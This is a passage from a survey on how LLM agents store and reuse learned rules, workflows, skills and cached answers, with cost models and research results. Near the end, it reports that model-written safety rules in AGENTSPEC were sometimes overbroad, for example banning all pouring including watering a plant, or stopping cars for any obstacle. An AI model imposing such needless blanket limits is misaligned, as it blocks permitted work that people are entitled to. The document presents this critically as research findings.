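A single playbook can also mix advice for tasks that have little in common. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for broader families and for general use. A rule should reach the general playbook only if evidence from several groups supports it, because advice that helps with one kind of task may harm another.

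### Workflows for websites

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) stored procedures for using websites, which they called workflows. Each workflow has a description and a series of steps, and each step records the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. In one workflow for a map site, the agent fills in the starting point and destination, selects a mode of transport, clicks a button and reports the distance and travel time.

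A model writes such workflows by looking for routines within episodes and replacing details such as place names with placeholders. In the map example, it kept the numbers that identified the fields on the page, such as 158 for the starting point. If those numbers changed, a model reading the workflow could still look for the right field, but a program that repeated the steps exactly would fail.

When the agent learns during a test, another model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the agent makes workflows only from those judged successful. It keeps a separate collection for each website and puts the workflows into its prompt, about seven on average. New workflows can build on old ones. For example, after learning to find a place by name, the agent extended that workflow to look up the place's zip code. The method has no step for correcting or deleting workflows.

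With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which are set on realistic websites. The best earlier system without human-written instructions for those sites completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when given only the simplified page descriptions that the workflow agent used. But the agent did just as well, at 35.6%, when its workflows came from a simple program that removed duplicates and invalid actions from past episodes and stored the rest unchanged. On this test, the benefit seems to have come from remembering earlier attempts rather than from generalising them. Generalising helped slightly on Mind2Web, another web test, where the agent got 45.1% of steps right with the model's workflows and 43.4% with the program's.

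Wang and colleagues also turned workflows into functions that the agent could call to run all the steps at once. The agent used these functions in only 18.5% of tasks, and it could not react while one was running. For example, typing "New York" on a flight-booking site may bring up a list of nearby airports, but an agent running a fixed sequence of steps cannot read the list before choosing.

Later systems change what agents store and how they update their memory. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), the Memp system revises its procedures as evidence accumulates. ReasoningBank keeps the reasoning behind earlier decisions, but its memory grows quickly and uses many tokens.

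### From program libraries to replay without a model

The best-known early skill library belongs to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a JavaScript program for it and revised the program for up to four rounds, using error reports and messages from the game. GPT-4 also judged, under a separate prompt, whether the program had achieved the task. If it had, Voyager added the program to the library.

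One of Voyager's skills is a program that checks whether the agent has enough cobblestone and sticks for a stone shovel, collects what is missing, places a crafting table and makes the shovel. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and software converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, Voyager retrieves the five programs whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of its plan and situation. GPT-4 can then call these programs from the new one it writes.

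Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Removing the GPT-4 verifier cut the number of items by 73%. But the verifier also made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

The researchers also moved the agent to a new world and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it succeeded every time, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 attempts but took 26 to 36 rounds, so the library's main benefit in this test was speed.

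Voyager still needed GPT-4 to write a program for each new task. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) criticises Voyager, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory for using a model to direct each step even when the agent already has a suitable routine. The paper's method converts successful episodes into a workflow that ordinary software runs, calling a model only at steps that need one.

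*SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for Android phones. A model first works through a task such as "Search for weather in Chrome", and a program checks the phone to confirm that the task succeeded. SkillDroid then saves the taps and typing as a skill named "Search for {search_query} in Chrome". If the user later makes the same request with a different search subject, SkillDroid fills in the new subject and repeats the actions without calling a model. If the wording differs, it compares embeddings to find a likely skill and asks a model to confirm the match.

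Buttons and text boxes can change between sessions, so SkillDroid records up to six features of each one and gives each feature a weight. The identifier the app's developer assigned has a weight of 0.40, the visible text 0.20 and the type of element 0.10. To find the same element later, SkillDroid scores each candidate by dividing the total weight of the matching features by the total weight of the recorded features.

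Suppose SkillDroid recorded those three features for a search box, with a total weight of 0.70. If only the text changes, the score is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so SkillDroid uses the box. If only the identifier changes, the score is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, which is too low. But if SkillDroid has detected small changes elsewhere on the screen, the threshold falls to 0.3, and 0.43 is high enough.

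When SkillDroid can't find an element, it calls a model for help with that step. If this isn't enough, the model takes over the task. If a skill fails more than half the time, the model performs the task from scratch so that SkillDroid can save a new version.

In 150 rounds with GPT-4o mini, SkillDroid completed 85.3% of tasks and made 5.8 model calls per round. The same agent without stored skills completed 62.0% and made 11.3 calls. Chen and colleagues report that replaying stored skills succeeded in all 79 rounds they counted, but this excludes 29 rounds in which replay broke down and the model took over. About three quarters of those 29 succeeded. Only 35 of the 79 successful replays needed no model calls.

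The success rate of the agent without skills fell from 80% in the first phase to 44% in the last, probably because the tasks got harder. The later phases had more difficult wording, and one added deliberate disruptions. Chen and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that such agents become less reliable with repeated use, but an agent with no memory cannot get worse through use.

### What deployed coding agents keep

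Everyday coding agents combine several of these forms. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads two kinds of notes at the start of each session. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions such as how to build and test the project, though Claude can draft the first version. Claude writes the other kind, called auto memory, when it judges that something will be useful later, such as a debugging insight or a preference learned from a user's correction.

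A CLAUDE.md file's scope determines who can edit it. An organisation's IT department can manage one that applies to all users and that they cannot exclude. A team shares its project file through version control, and each user can also have private files. Auto memory is on by default and belongs to one project. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that memory.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar division, but its memories are off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* says they can include preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. It advises teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md files or other shared documentation instead of relying on memories.

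OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex combines the AGENTS.md files from the project's main folder down to the current one. Later files override earlier ones, so the most specific instructions take priority. But Codex stops adding files when they reach 32 kibibytes in total. Because it starts with the most general file, a long one can leave no room for the specific instructions that should override it.

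Both companies also support skills, which OpenAI's *Customization* recommends for repeatable processes. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a common format in which each skill is a folder of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At first, the agent loads only a short description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when it needs them, and can run the scripts without loading their code into the prompt. People still write most skills by hand, but EvoSkill generates them by analysing an agent's failures.

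### Exact triggers and the model's judgement

The table compares how Soar and these newer designs bring a stored item into use.

| Stored item | What brings it into use | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Soar chunk | Its conditions match working memory | Soar applies it |
| TRAN rule | A keyword search ranks it in the top three | The model decides whether to follow it |
| ExpeL insight | It is in every prompt | The model decides whether to follow it |
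| ACE bullet | It is in the playbook | The model decides, with the counters as a guide |
| Web workflow | The task is on the same website | The model decides whether to follow it |
| Voyager skill | Its description resembles the plan | GPT-4 decides whether to call it in a new program |
| SkillDroid skill | The request fits its pattern, or a model confirms the match | Software repeats the stored actions |

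Text lessons are more flexible than symbolic rules because the model decides when to apply them. A model that reads "eggs go in the fridge" may correctly exclude chocolate eggs, even if nobody has added that exception. But it may also fail to apply the lesson to ordinary eggs. A faulty symbolic rule fails the same way each time its conditions match, which makes the fault easier to reproduce.

Models can also follow a lesson too closely. On Mind2Web, agents with workflows chose the right part of the page more often than a comparison agent, but were slightly worse at choosing what to do with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workflows sometimes led agents to choose actions that didn't suit the current page.

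Claude Code lets users attach an exact condition to a text rule. For example, a rule about checking input can load only when Claude reads files in a particular folder. The condition controls when the rule enters the prompt, but Claude still decides how to act on it. Anthropic describes all such instructions as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two that conflict. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a check that runs before Claude uses a tool.

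## When does keeping an answer cost less than asking again?

A stored item can save model calls and still be a bad bargain if it is often wrong. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, combine both effects in one sum. They measure cost in steps, where a step is usually one model call. Live reasoning, which means working the answer out afresh, takes m steps and is right with probability a. A stored item takes one step and is right with probability r, its reliability. L is the price of an error, also in steps. The expected costs are:

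- Stored item: 1 + L(1 − r)
- Live reasoning: m + L(1 − a)

Reuse pays when the first is smaller than the second. Subtracting L from both sides gives 1 − Lr < m − La, which rearranges to Lr > La − (m − 1). Dividing by L gives the break-even condition:

r > a − (m − 1)/L

Suppose live reasoning takes four steps and is right 90% of the time, using a stored item takes one step, and each error counts as 20 more steps. Live reasoning then has an expected total of 4 + 20 × 0.1 = 6 steps. The stored item has a lower total only if its reliability is above 0.9 − 3/20 = 0.75, the point at which its total is also 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. At a reliability of 0.85 its total is 4, so it is worth using even though it is wrong more often than live reasoning. At 0.6 its total is 9, so live reasoning is better.

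A stored item must be more reliable when the penalty for an error is larger. If the penalty is only 5 steps, a stored item is worth using when its reliability is above 0.30. The threshold is 0.87 for a penalty of 100 steps and 0.897 for 1,000. A robot might therefore keep a doubtful rule about where eggs go but ask again about medicines. The threshold never exceeds a, the accuracy of live reasoning, so a stored item that is at least that accurate is always worth using if it also saves steps.

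Storing an answer is more worthwhile when reaching it takes a long chain of reasoning. Asking again means repeating more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. One small model that Zhou and colleagues tested correctly answered 63% of questions with two links in the chain, but only 19% of those with four.

The condition leaves out the work of making and checking the item. If that takes 12 steps and each use saves 2, the agent breaks even on the sixth use. CogRec's falling rate of model calls shows the savings, but not whether they made up for its errors. In a coding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents kept working programs for reuse and tested each one alongside live reasoning before relying on it. Compared with always reasoning live, this took 23% fewer steps but 17% more model calls, because running a program also counted as a step. Accuracy rose by 8.7 percentage points.

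### Semantic caches

A semantic cache can reuse a stored answer even when the new question is worded differently. It converts the new question into an embedding, finds the stored question whose embedding is closest, and returns its answer if the two are similar enough. GPTCache, an early open-source example, uses one similarity threshold for every question.

Similar questions can need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of one customer asking how to pause a subscription and another asking how to cancel one. In their benchmarks, a loose similarity threshold for reusing answers led to wrong answers on 11–34% of requests. A human check found mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, so those figures are somewhat too high.

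A newer cache, vCache, lets the operator set an error budget δ, the largest acceptable share of queries that receive a wrong stored answer. For each stored question, it fits a curve relating similarity to the chance that reuse is correct, then uses the curve to make a pessimistic estimate of the chance of error. If δ is 1% and that estimate is 4%, vCache returns the stored answer a quarter of the time, at random, and otherwise calls the model. The estimated chance of giving a wrong stored answer is then 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%. If the estimate is 1% or less, vCache always reuses the answer.

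Each call to the model also lets vCache check the stored answer against a new one. vCache counts the stored answer as correct if the two agree, even if both make the same mistake. When Zhou and colleagues ran a similar cache on a weak model, the cache was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 37.9% for live reasoning.

vCache's caution is expensive. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that it used only 12–55% of its budget on three public sets of queries. It needs four comparisons for a stored question before it will reuse the answer, and in 33–64% of cases the closest question had fewer. Their own cache, Surplus, pools the evidence from different wordings of a question and spends the budget on the least risky queries first. It also sends a random sample of the queries it could have answered to the model as an audit.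 If it audits one in ten and finds three errors, it estimates that it has given 27 wrong answers to the queries it didn't audit. It becomes stricter when its estimated errors run ahead of the budget.

With the error rate limited to 1%, vCache answered 16.4% of chat prompts and 3.5% of search queries from storage, while Surplus answered 25.5% and 6.9%. Under the heaviest load in a separate test, Surplus cut the average response time by 32% and vCache by 24%. Across 15 combinations of query set and error limit, Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15, vCache in 14, and a fixed threshold of 0.97 in only 9. The fixed threshold's worst error rate was ten times the limit.

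The 1% error budget is a share of all queries, including those that go to the model. If Surplus uses the whole budget on search queries, one in every 6.9 stored answers it returns is wrong. Each reuse saves one model call, so the cache is worth using only if an error costs less than about seven calls. For chat prompts, the limit is about 25 calls.

Another way to reduce errors is to check a match before using it. Xin and Abouelseoud gave a verifier the new question and the stored answer whenever their similarity score made a match likely but not nearly certain. With a perfect verifier, the share of requests the cache could answer rose by 20–28 percentage points at the same error rate. With a small ready-made model as the verifier, the gain was at most 3.1 points on chat prompts, and the cache did worse on search queries. After training on examples from each dataset, that model beat a fixed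 threshold in all 18 comparisons. But on several years of customer-support messages, the share of matches that were correct drifted over time, and the same kind of training made results worse.

*MVR-cache* (2026) instead improves the similarity measure by learning to split prompts into segments and comparing several embeddings. This reduced the overhead of running the language model by up to 6% under the same error limit, but the main experiments required separate training for each dataset.

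Most of these tests used single questions, but an agent's request often depends on what has already happened, so two identically worded requests may need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud cite a study by Atalar and colleagues, which found that in conversations with several turns, embedding distance poorly predicted whether an answer could be safely reused.

### Small models trained on the answers

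A semantic cache is useful only when someone asks nearly the same question again, but a student model that keeps learning from a larger model's answers can also handle new questions of a familiar kind. Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) call this neural caching in *Cache & Distil*. Their student, T5-base, labelled a stream of texts, and the system could send a limited number of them to the teacher, a larger OpenAI model. After every 1,000 requests, they retrained the student on all the teacher's answers so far.

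The main decision is when to call the teacher. One rule, margin sampling, calls it when the student gives its two most likely labels almost equal probability. Another compares the current student with four earlier versions and calls the teacher when they disagree. Across four tasks and a range of budgets, the system averaged 75.7% accuracy with margin sampling and 75.5% with the second rule. It averaged 74.5% when it used up all its calls at the start and 72.8% when it spread them at random. The teacher alone would have averaged about 79%.

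The researchers also tried calling the teacher whenever a text was unlike any it had already labelled, much like a semantic cache. This averaged 73.9%. Few of the texts were rewordings of one another, so similarity matching had little chance to help.

When the researchers removed the teacher's wrong answers from the training data, the system's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. A student learns from thousands of answers, so isolated mistakes may largely cancel out, whereas a symbolic rule can come from a single reply. Mistakes that the teacher makes consistently would not cancel out.

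In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained two students on GPT-3.5's answers. One was a very simple statistical model, and the other was BERT-base, a small language model. At first, GPT-3.5 handled every text, and its answers also trained a separate component for each student to predict when that student would be wrong. Later texts went to the statistical model first, then to BERT-base and finally to GPT-3.5, moving on only if the predicted chance of an error was above 50%.

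The table gives accuracy under limits on GPT-3.5 calls. The savings are approximate and come from runs that stayed just within those limits.

| Task | Limit on GPT-3.5 calls | GPT-3.5 calls saved | Accuracy with students | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 600 | 90% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Judging film reviews | 3,800 | 70% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| Naming emotions | 2,700 | 30% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
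| Checking facts | 2,800 | 20% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

The savings were smallest for fact-checking, which requires knowledge that the students lacked. They were largest for detecting hate speech, which only about one post in nine contained. A program that labelled every post harmless would therefore have been 89% accurate, more than either system, so the share of hateful posts caught is a better measure. That share was 82.4% with the students and 83.3% for GPT-3.5 alone.

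Nie and colleagues also changed the order of the film reviews, so that the students received short ones first or no comedies until the last third. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, accuracy changed by about half a percentage point at most. But the correct label for each review stayed the same in these tests. If the correct labels changed, the students could adjust only through new GPT-3.5 answers, and a confident student rarely sends a text to GPT-3.5. The system also sends some texts directly to GPT-3.5 at random, but less often over time.

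More recent work avoids retraining. The system in *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) finds the stronger model's answers to similar questions and puts them in the weaker model's prompt. The weaker model became more accurate on all four benchmarks, and the system called the stronger model less often. The examples are stored as text, so people can delete bad ones.

### Rules that slow an agent down

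Researchers on rule-learning systems found in the 1980s that an agent can spend more time checking whether its rules apply than the rules save. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, credit Steven Minton with identifying this "utility problem" and divide it into two parts. A single rule can be very slow to check, or the agent can have so many rules that checking them all takes too long.

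Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, studied slow individual rules in Soar by measuring eight tasks before and after chunking. In every task, chunking greatly reduced the number of actions that Soar's rules carried out, but in four of them it increased the total time spent checking rules. The table shows two tasks where that time increased and two where it did not.

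| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 times faster |
| Water jugs | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 times faster |
| Grid | 13.5 times | about 16 times | 1.2 times slower |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | about 25 times | 4 times slower |

The problem came from the number of ways a rule could partly match, not from the number of rules, since Soar learned only five chunks in the magic-square task. Suppose Soar learns a rule that applies if a path of ten links connects two points on a map. If each point links to three others, the program that checks the rule may have to follow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths.

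The agent could avoid most of that work when it first reasoned out the answer. In Kim and Rosenbloom's example, a rule makes the agent prefer moves in the right direction, so it reaches the goal after trying one path. Learning methods usually leave such preferences out of the new rule, because the preferences affect how quickly the agent finds an answer, not whether the answer is correct. The new rule therefore applies more widely, but checking it can mean trying every path.

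Tambe and colleagues restricted the language in which people wrote Soar's rules so that no rule could produce this explosion. With this restriction, a task may need many more rules, and the learned ones may be too narrow. Kim and Rosenbloom instead kept the preferences in the learned rule. They proved that using such a rule never takes more computation than the reasoning it replaced, though the rule may also be somewhat narrower. Slow chunks were rare in any case. Tambe and colleagues knew of only these four tasks that produced them, among several dozen in Soar's history.

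The number of rules turned out to be manageable. Kim and Rosenbloom cite work by Robert Doorenbos in which a system learned more than a million rules, while the computation needed to check them grew more slowly than their number. The matching program limited this growth by sharing tests between rules and skipping irrelevant ones.

### Long prompts and wrong matches

Text memories have no such matching program, so the model has to read every lesson in its prompt, whether or not the lesson applies. Claude Code loads up to 25 kilobytes of its own notes, which is roughly 6,000 tokens of English. Over a session of 30 model calls, that comes to 180,000 tokens of reading, although some providers charge less for text repeated from one call to the next.

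The break-even condition needs a small change for lessons, because the model still reasons after reading them. Suppose an agent without lessons takes 10 steps and is right 80% of the time. With L at 20, the expected cost is 10 + 20 × 0.2 = 14. Lessons cut the number of steps to 8 and raise accuracy to 85%, but the longer prompt makes each step cost 1.5 times as much. The expected cost rises to 8 × 1.5 + 20 × 0.15 = 15, even though the agent is more accurate and takes fewer steps. Soar's slow chunks had the same effect. If the lessons made each step cost only 1.25 times as much, the total would be 13 and they would be worth keeping.

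Retrieving only a few relevant lessons keeps the prompt short, but the agent may retrieve the wrong ones. The reliability r must include these mistakes. Suppose a stored answer is right 95% of the time when it fits the question, but the agent picks a fitting answer only 80% of the time. If every other match leads to an error, r is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, barely above the threshold of 0.75 in the first example. Improving retrieval would help more than improving the stored answers, since it could raise r as high as 0.95 rather than 0.8.

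### What cheaper models change

L measures the harm from an error in steps, so it rises when steps become cheaper and the harm stays the same. If a mistake costs $2 and a model call costs 10 cents, L is 20, and with m = 4 and a = 0.9 the bar is again 0.75. If the price of a call falls to 1 cent, L becomes 200 and the bar rises to 0.885.

At the old price, a rule with a reliability of 0.8 would be worth using, because it costs 50 cents per use and live reasoning costs 60. At the new price, the rule costs 41 cents and live reasoning costs 24, so the agent should go back to asking the model, even though the rule is as reliable as before.

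Better models raise the bar further by increasing a. Longer tasks lower it. If live reasoning takes 40 steps instead of 4, the bar at the new price is 0.705. An agent may also keep a rule because it is faster than live reasoning, but this calculation leaves out speed unless waiting time is given a monetary value.

Cheaper calls also make it harder to recover the cost of human review. Suppose a person spends $5 worth of time checking a rule that, like live reasoning, is right 90% of the time. At 10 cents a call, each use of the rule saves 30 cents, so the review pays for itself after 17 uses. At 1 cent a call, each use saves 3 cents, so the review pays for itself after 167 uses.

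## Why are some learned rules wrong from the start?

Many rules are already wrong when the agent stores them, before later rewriting can damage them or the facts behind them can change. Sometimes the language model gave a bad answer. In other cases, which need different checks, the agent turned a good answer into a bad rule, for example by leaving out a condition or treating one case as typical.

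### An answer that does not fit the robot or the household

A language model can be right about kitchens in general and still give a robot an answer the robot cannot use. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) presents STARS, a method that filters out such answers before the robot learns from them. An answer is viable if the robot can parse it, find the objects it mentions and carry out the action with its own body. The answer must also match what the particular user wants.

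The robot asks the language model for a goal for each object, such as having the mug in the cupboard with the door closed. The robot then plans the actions itself, and Soar's chunking turns a successful plan into rules. If the goal is wrong, the rules will be wrong too, even if the planning is perfect.

STARS stands for Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection, and it works in that order:

- **Search tree.** The robot sends GPT-3 a prompt that describes the object and gives examples of well-formed goals. It then follows several of the most probable continuations to collect a range of replies. In earlier work, the researchers had made GPT-3's sampling more random instead, which produced many duplicates and more unusable replies.
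- **Analysis.** The robot simulates using each reply to find out whether it is viable. A goal of having the dish rack in the cabinet fails because the robot cannot grasp the rack.
- **Repair.** The robot adds the failed reply to the prompt with a short correction, such as "No. Rack is not grabbable", and searches again.
- **Selection.** The robot gives GPT-4 a numbered list of the remaining goals and asks for the number of the most reasonable one.

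If a person is available, the robot asks whether the selected goal is correct. If the person says no, the robot selects another from the remaining goals. If the person rejects them all, they have to state the goal.

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS on a simulated robot that tidied a kitchen with 35 objects, put away 15 groceries and cleared 12 objects from a desk. The baseline used a similar prompt and chose the reply that GPT-3 gave the highest average probability. The table shows the share of goal conditions the robot met.

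| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search tree only | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search tree, analysis and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| All of STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| All of STARS, with a person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Collecting more replies did not help by itself, nor did asking GPT-4 to choose among unchecked ones. Most of the replies were not viable: 58% for the groceries, over 70% for the kitchen and 85% for the office. Asking GPT-4 to choose raised the scores for groceries and the office only after analysis had removed the unviable replies. The baseline found a fully suitable goal for 15 of the 35 kitchen objects, whereas STARS found at least one for every object.

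Even so, every goal STARS used in the kitchen was reasonable for some household, but not always for this one. The researchers had decided that dishes on the table were dirty, so a mug there belonged in the sink or dishwasher, while a mug in the dish rack belonged in the cupboard. The robot could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. Simulation could not reveal that putting a dirty mug in the cupboard was a mistake, because it fits there as well as a clean one. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table were dirty, that bottles and cans were empty and that non-perishable food belonged in the pantry, the kitchen score rose to 92.5%.

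The perfect scores with a person are unsurprising, since that person could reject or replace any goal. The more useful result is that STARS reduced the person's work. In the kitchen, the user had to give 127 words of instruction with STARS, compared with 403 with the baseline, and accepted 69% of the proposed goals, up from 33%. But the robot used about 138,000 tokens with STARS, compared with 42,000 with the baseline.

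When the user later asked for the same tasks again, the robot completed them all without calling a model or needing more help. It had learned from goals that a person had confirmed. A robot that learned without that confirmation would presumably repeat its mistakes, also without calling a model.

### A missing condition

STARS checks a goal for one object in one place, but a general rule also applies in situations that nobody has checked. Zhu and Simmons describe a pick-up rule that does not check whether the object is already at its destination, so a robot that has just moved a mug from the counter to a shelf picks it up again.

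The agent cannot find this fault by testing the rule on the situation that produced it. In that situation the mug is on the counter, so the rule applies correctly with or without the missing condition. The agent would have to test the rule on a mug that is already on the shelf.

When their agent detects the resulting loop, GPT-4 supplies a different action, and the agent stores a rule for that action too. The original rule is still wrong, so both rules apply to a mug on the shelf, and the agent chooses between them by their utilities. The critic may add the missing condition later if it detects the problem.

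Loop detection also misses any over-general rule that lets the agent finish its task. A robot that puts chocolate eggs in the fridge never returns to an earlier state, so there is no loop to detect.

Software can also drop a condition when it turns a comparison into a rule. CogRec asks a model to choose between tied films, but the example rule in Hu and colleagues' paper describes only the winner, so it can recreate the tie. Suppose a user likes science fiction and dystopian films, and two candidates belong to both genres. The rule matches four times, once for each pairing of film and genre, and adds four proposals but no preference between the films.

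To settle the tie, a rule would have to refer to both films and the feature that separates them, and its action would have to rank one film above the other. A simple check would be to return the agent to the original tie with the new rule loaded and see whether it can now choose. CogRec's rate of model calls fell, which suggests that the rules it actually ran did settle some ties.

### Reasoning that a rule cannot summarise

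Chunking learns from a record of rule firings rather than a model's stated reasons, but the Soar manual lists several kinds of reasoning that this record does not fully capture.

One cause is reasoning from the absence of a fact. Suppose a robot uses a substate to check whether a container is safe to microwave. One rule creates a warning if the container is metal, and another approves any container without a warning. The robot approves a glass bowl. Chunking could trace a warning back to the rule that created it, but here there is no warning to trace, so it leaves out the test for metal. The resulting chunk approves metal tins as well.

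If the robot kept its warnings in the superstate, as the manual recommends, chunking could include the absence of a warning as a condition. Soar can also reject every chunk that depends on an absence in the substate, but this filter is off by default. Many such chunks are harmless, and in some agents the filter would prevent all learning.

According to the manual, Soar also discards chunks that depend on random choices, including those based on numeric preferences or reinforcement learning. But the same chapter later describes the filter for absences as the only one available in version 9.6.0. Designers should therefore test whether their version discards chunks that depend on random choices.

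A chunk can also be wrong because it leaves out the preferences that guided choices within the substate. Suppose one rule proposes any empty surface for a hot pan, and another gives preference to heatproof ones. The robot chooses the stone worktop. The chunk requires an empty surface but not a heatproof one, so next time the robot may put the pan on a plastic tray. Soar has a setting that adds the relevant preferences to the chunk's conditions. It is off by default because it takes extra computation and many agents do not need it.

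Sometimes an agent draws a conclusion because it has no options left to try. For example, a robot might search every cupboard and conclude that there are no eggs. Nothing in the superstate records that the search was complete, so the chunk would have no conditions, and Soar rejects it. But the conclusion remains, and a later chunk that uses it can be over-general. Designers can add a special test that stops Soar from building chunks on such a conclusion, a solution the manual calls "a bit of a hack".

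Even a chunk that isn't over-general can be wrong, because it can apply in the right situation but give a different result from the original reasoning. Suppose milk and fish are both on the counter. The robot notes once that something needs cooling and proposes one trip to fetch a cool box. The chunk learned from this reasoning matches the milk and the fish separately, so it proposes two trips.

A chunk can be more dangerous when its conditions omit a fact recalled from long-term memory. Suppose the robot recalls, in a substate, that a guest has no allergies, and decides to serve a nut cake. Soar treats the recalled fact as part of the substate, so the chunk does not include it as a condition, and the robot may later serve nut cake to a guest who is allergic. Chunking also has no access to why memory returned one item instead of another, and the stored fact may change later. The designer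 can make the fact a condition by having the robot recall it in a higher state.

That remedy would not suit an agent that learns from instructions, because the agent relies on the same omission to apply a new rule without asking again. Its designers have to add tests of the real situation instead.

Soar helps designers find suspect chunks. Its statistics include counts of chunks that relied on something being absent from the substate or on recalled knowledge, and its explain command shows which rule firings produced a particular chunk.

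### One case taken for a pattern

An agent may also write a rule that fits everything it has seen so far but is false in general. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for Minecraft and simulated household tasks that tests its rules against records of past actions. Before acting, the agent asks a language model to predict whether each planned action will succeed, and afterwards it compares the predictions with what happened. A model reads the records and writes rules about when actions fail, such as that mining fails if the tool is unsuitable for the material. It revises rules that conflict with the records and translates the rules into Python. Ordinary software then runs each rule on the recorded actions and discards any rule that makes a wrong prediction.

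The software next selects a small set of rules that corrects as many of the model's wrong predictions as possible. It maximises

Σ yⱼ − λ Σ xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if it keeps rule i, yⱼ is 1 if at least one kept rule corrects wrong prediction j, and λ is a small penalty for each rule. If one rule corrects six wrong predictions and another corrects two of the same six, the second rule adds only a penalty, so the software drops it. It also drops rules that cover only cases the model already predicted correctly.

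The agent completed 69% of Minecraft tasks on average when the model used the rules to predict outcomes, compared with 38% when it predicted without them. But one of the six Minecraft rules that survived looks false. It says that gathering fails whenever the light from the sky is below its maximum, yet players can pick flowers and collect wood at night. The agent's attempts in dim light may have failed for another reason, such as poor visibility, and the records evidently contained no successful attempt that contradicted the rule. The researchers' measure did not reveal the problem, because after one round of learning the gathering rules covered 100% of the model's wrong predictions about gathering, more than for any other type of action.

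A check against records can remove only the rules that the records contradict. Suppose a rule is wrong in 10% of the cases it covers. Its chance of passing 10 independent cases is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and its chance of passing 30 is about 4%. But thirty attempts to gather in the same dark forest are not independent, so they are much weaker evidence than thirty attempts in different places. An agent that follows a rule against gathering in dim light also stops producing the cases that could disprove the rule. A single fluke in the records is also enough for the check to remove a rule that is nearly always right.

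Models make similar mistakes when they write safety rules from descriptions and examples. In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) developed a language for rules that interrupt an agent before it does something dangerous. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. They had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for coding agents, household robots and self-driving cars. For the coding agents and robots, they gave o1 a tenth of the dangerous tasks as examples and tested the rules on the rest.

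The rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code and 95.56% of the dangerous household tasks. In driving, where o1 had received no example scenarios, they prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios. The researchers also report a "recall" of 70.96% for the household rules, but their explanation is hard to reconcile with the 95.56%, so it is unclear how often the rules blocked safe tasks.

Some of o1's rules were too specific to the examples. A rule against deleting critical system files might protect only the files named in the examples. Other rules lacked a necessary check. One was meant to stop the robot from misplacing a lighted candle, but it did not check whether the robot was picking one up. In the driving tests, a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

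Other rules were too broad. Given a vague instruction not to pour liquids in ways that might be unsafe, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The researchers' rule blocked pouring only onto things that should not get wet. Another of o1's rules made a car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. The researchers' version instead adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking once the vehicle ahead was within ten metres. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise instructions.

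GPT-5, a later model, made the same two kinds of mistake in the tests reported in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026). Their system checks for harm after each action, has the agent repair any damage, and then writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. One of GPT-5's conditions for detecting harm was "put metal fork in microwave", which misses other hazardous objects. Another was "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which does not identify what the agent did wrong and can cause false alarms. GPT-5 also proposed remedies the agent could not carry out, such as restoring a file it had permanently deleted.

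The table compares how often the two sets of rules detected harm when it occurred. The figures for the researchers' rules combine results across all types of risk.

| Agent | Rules written by the researchers | Rules written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 96% | 85% |
| Household robot | 100% | 96% |
| Browser agent | 94% | 89% |

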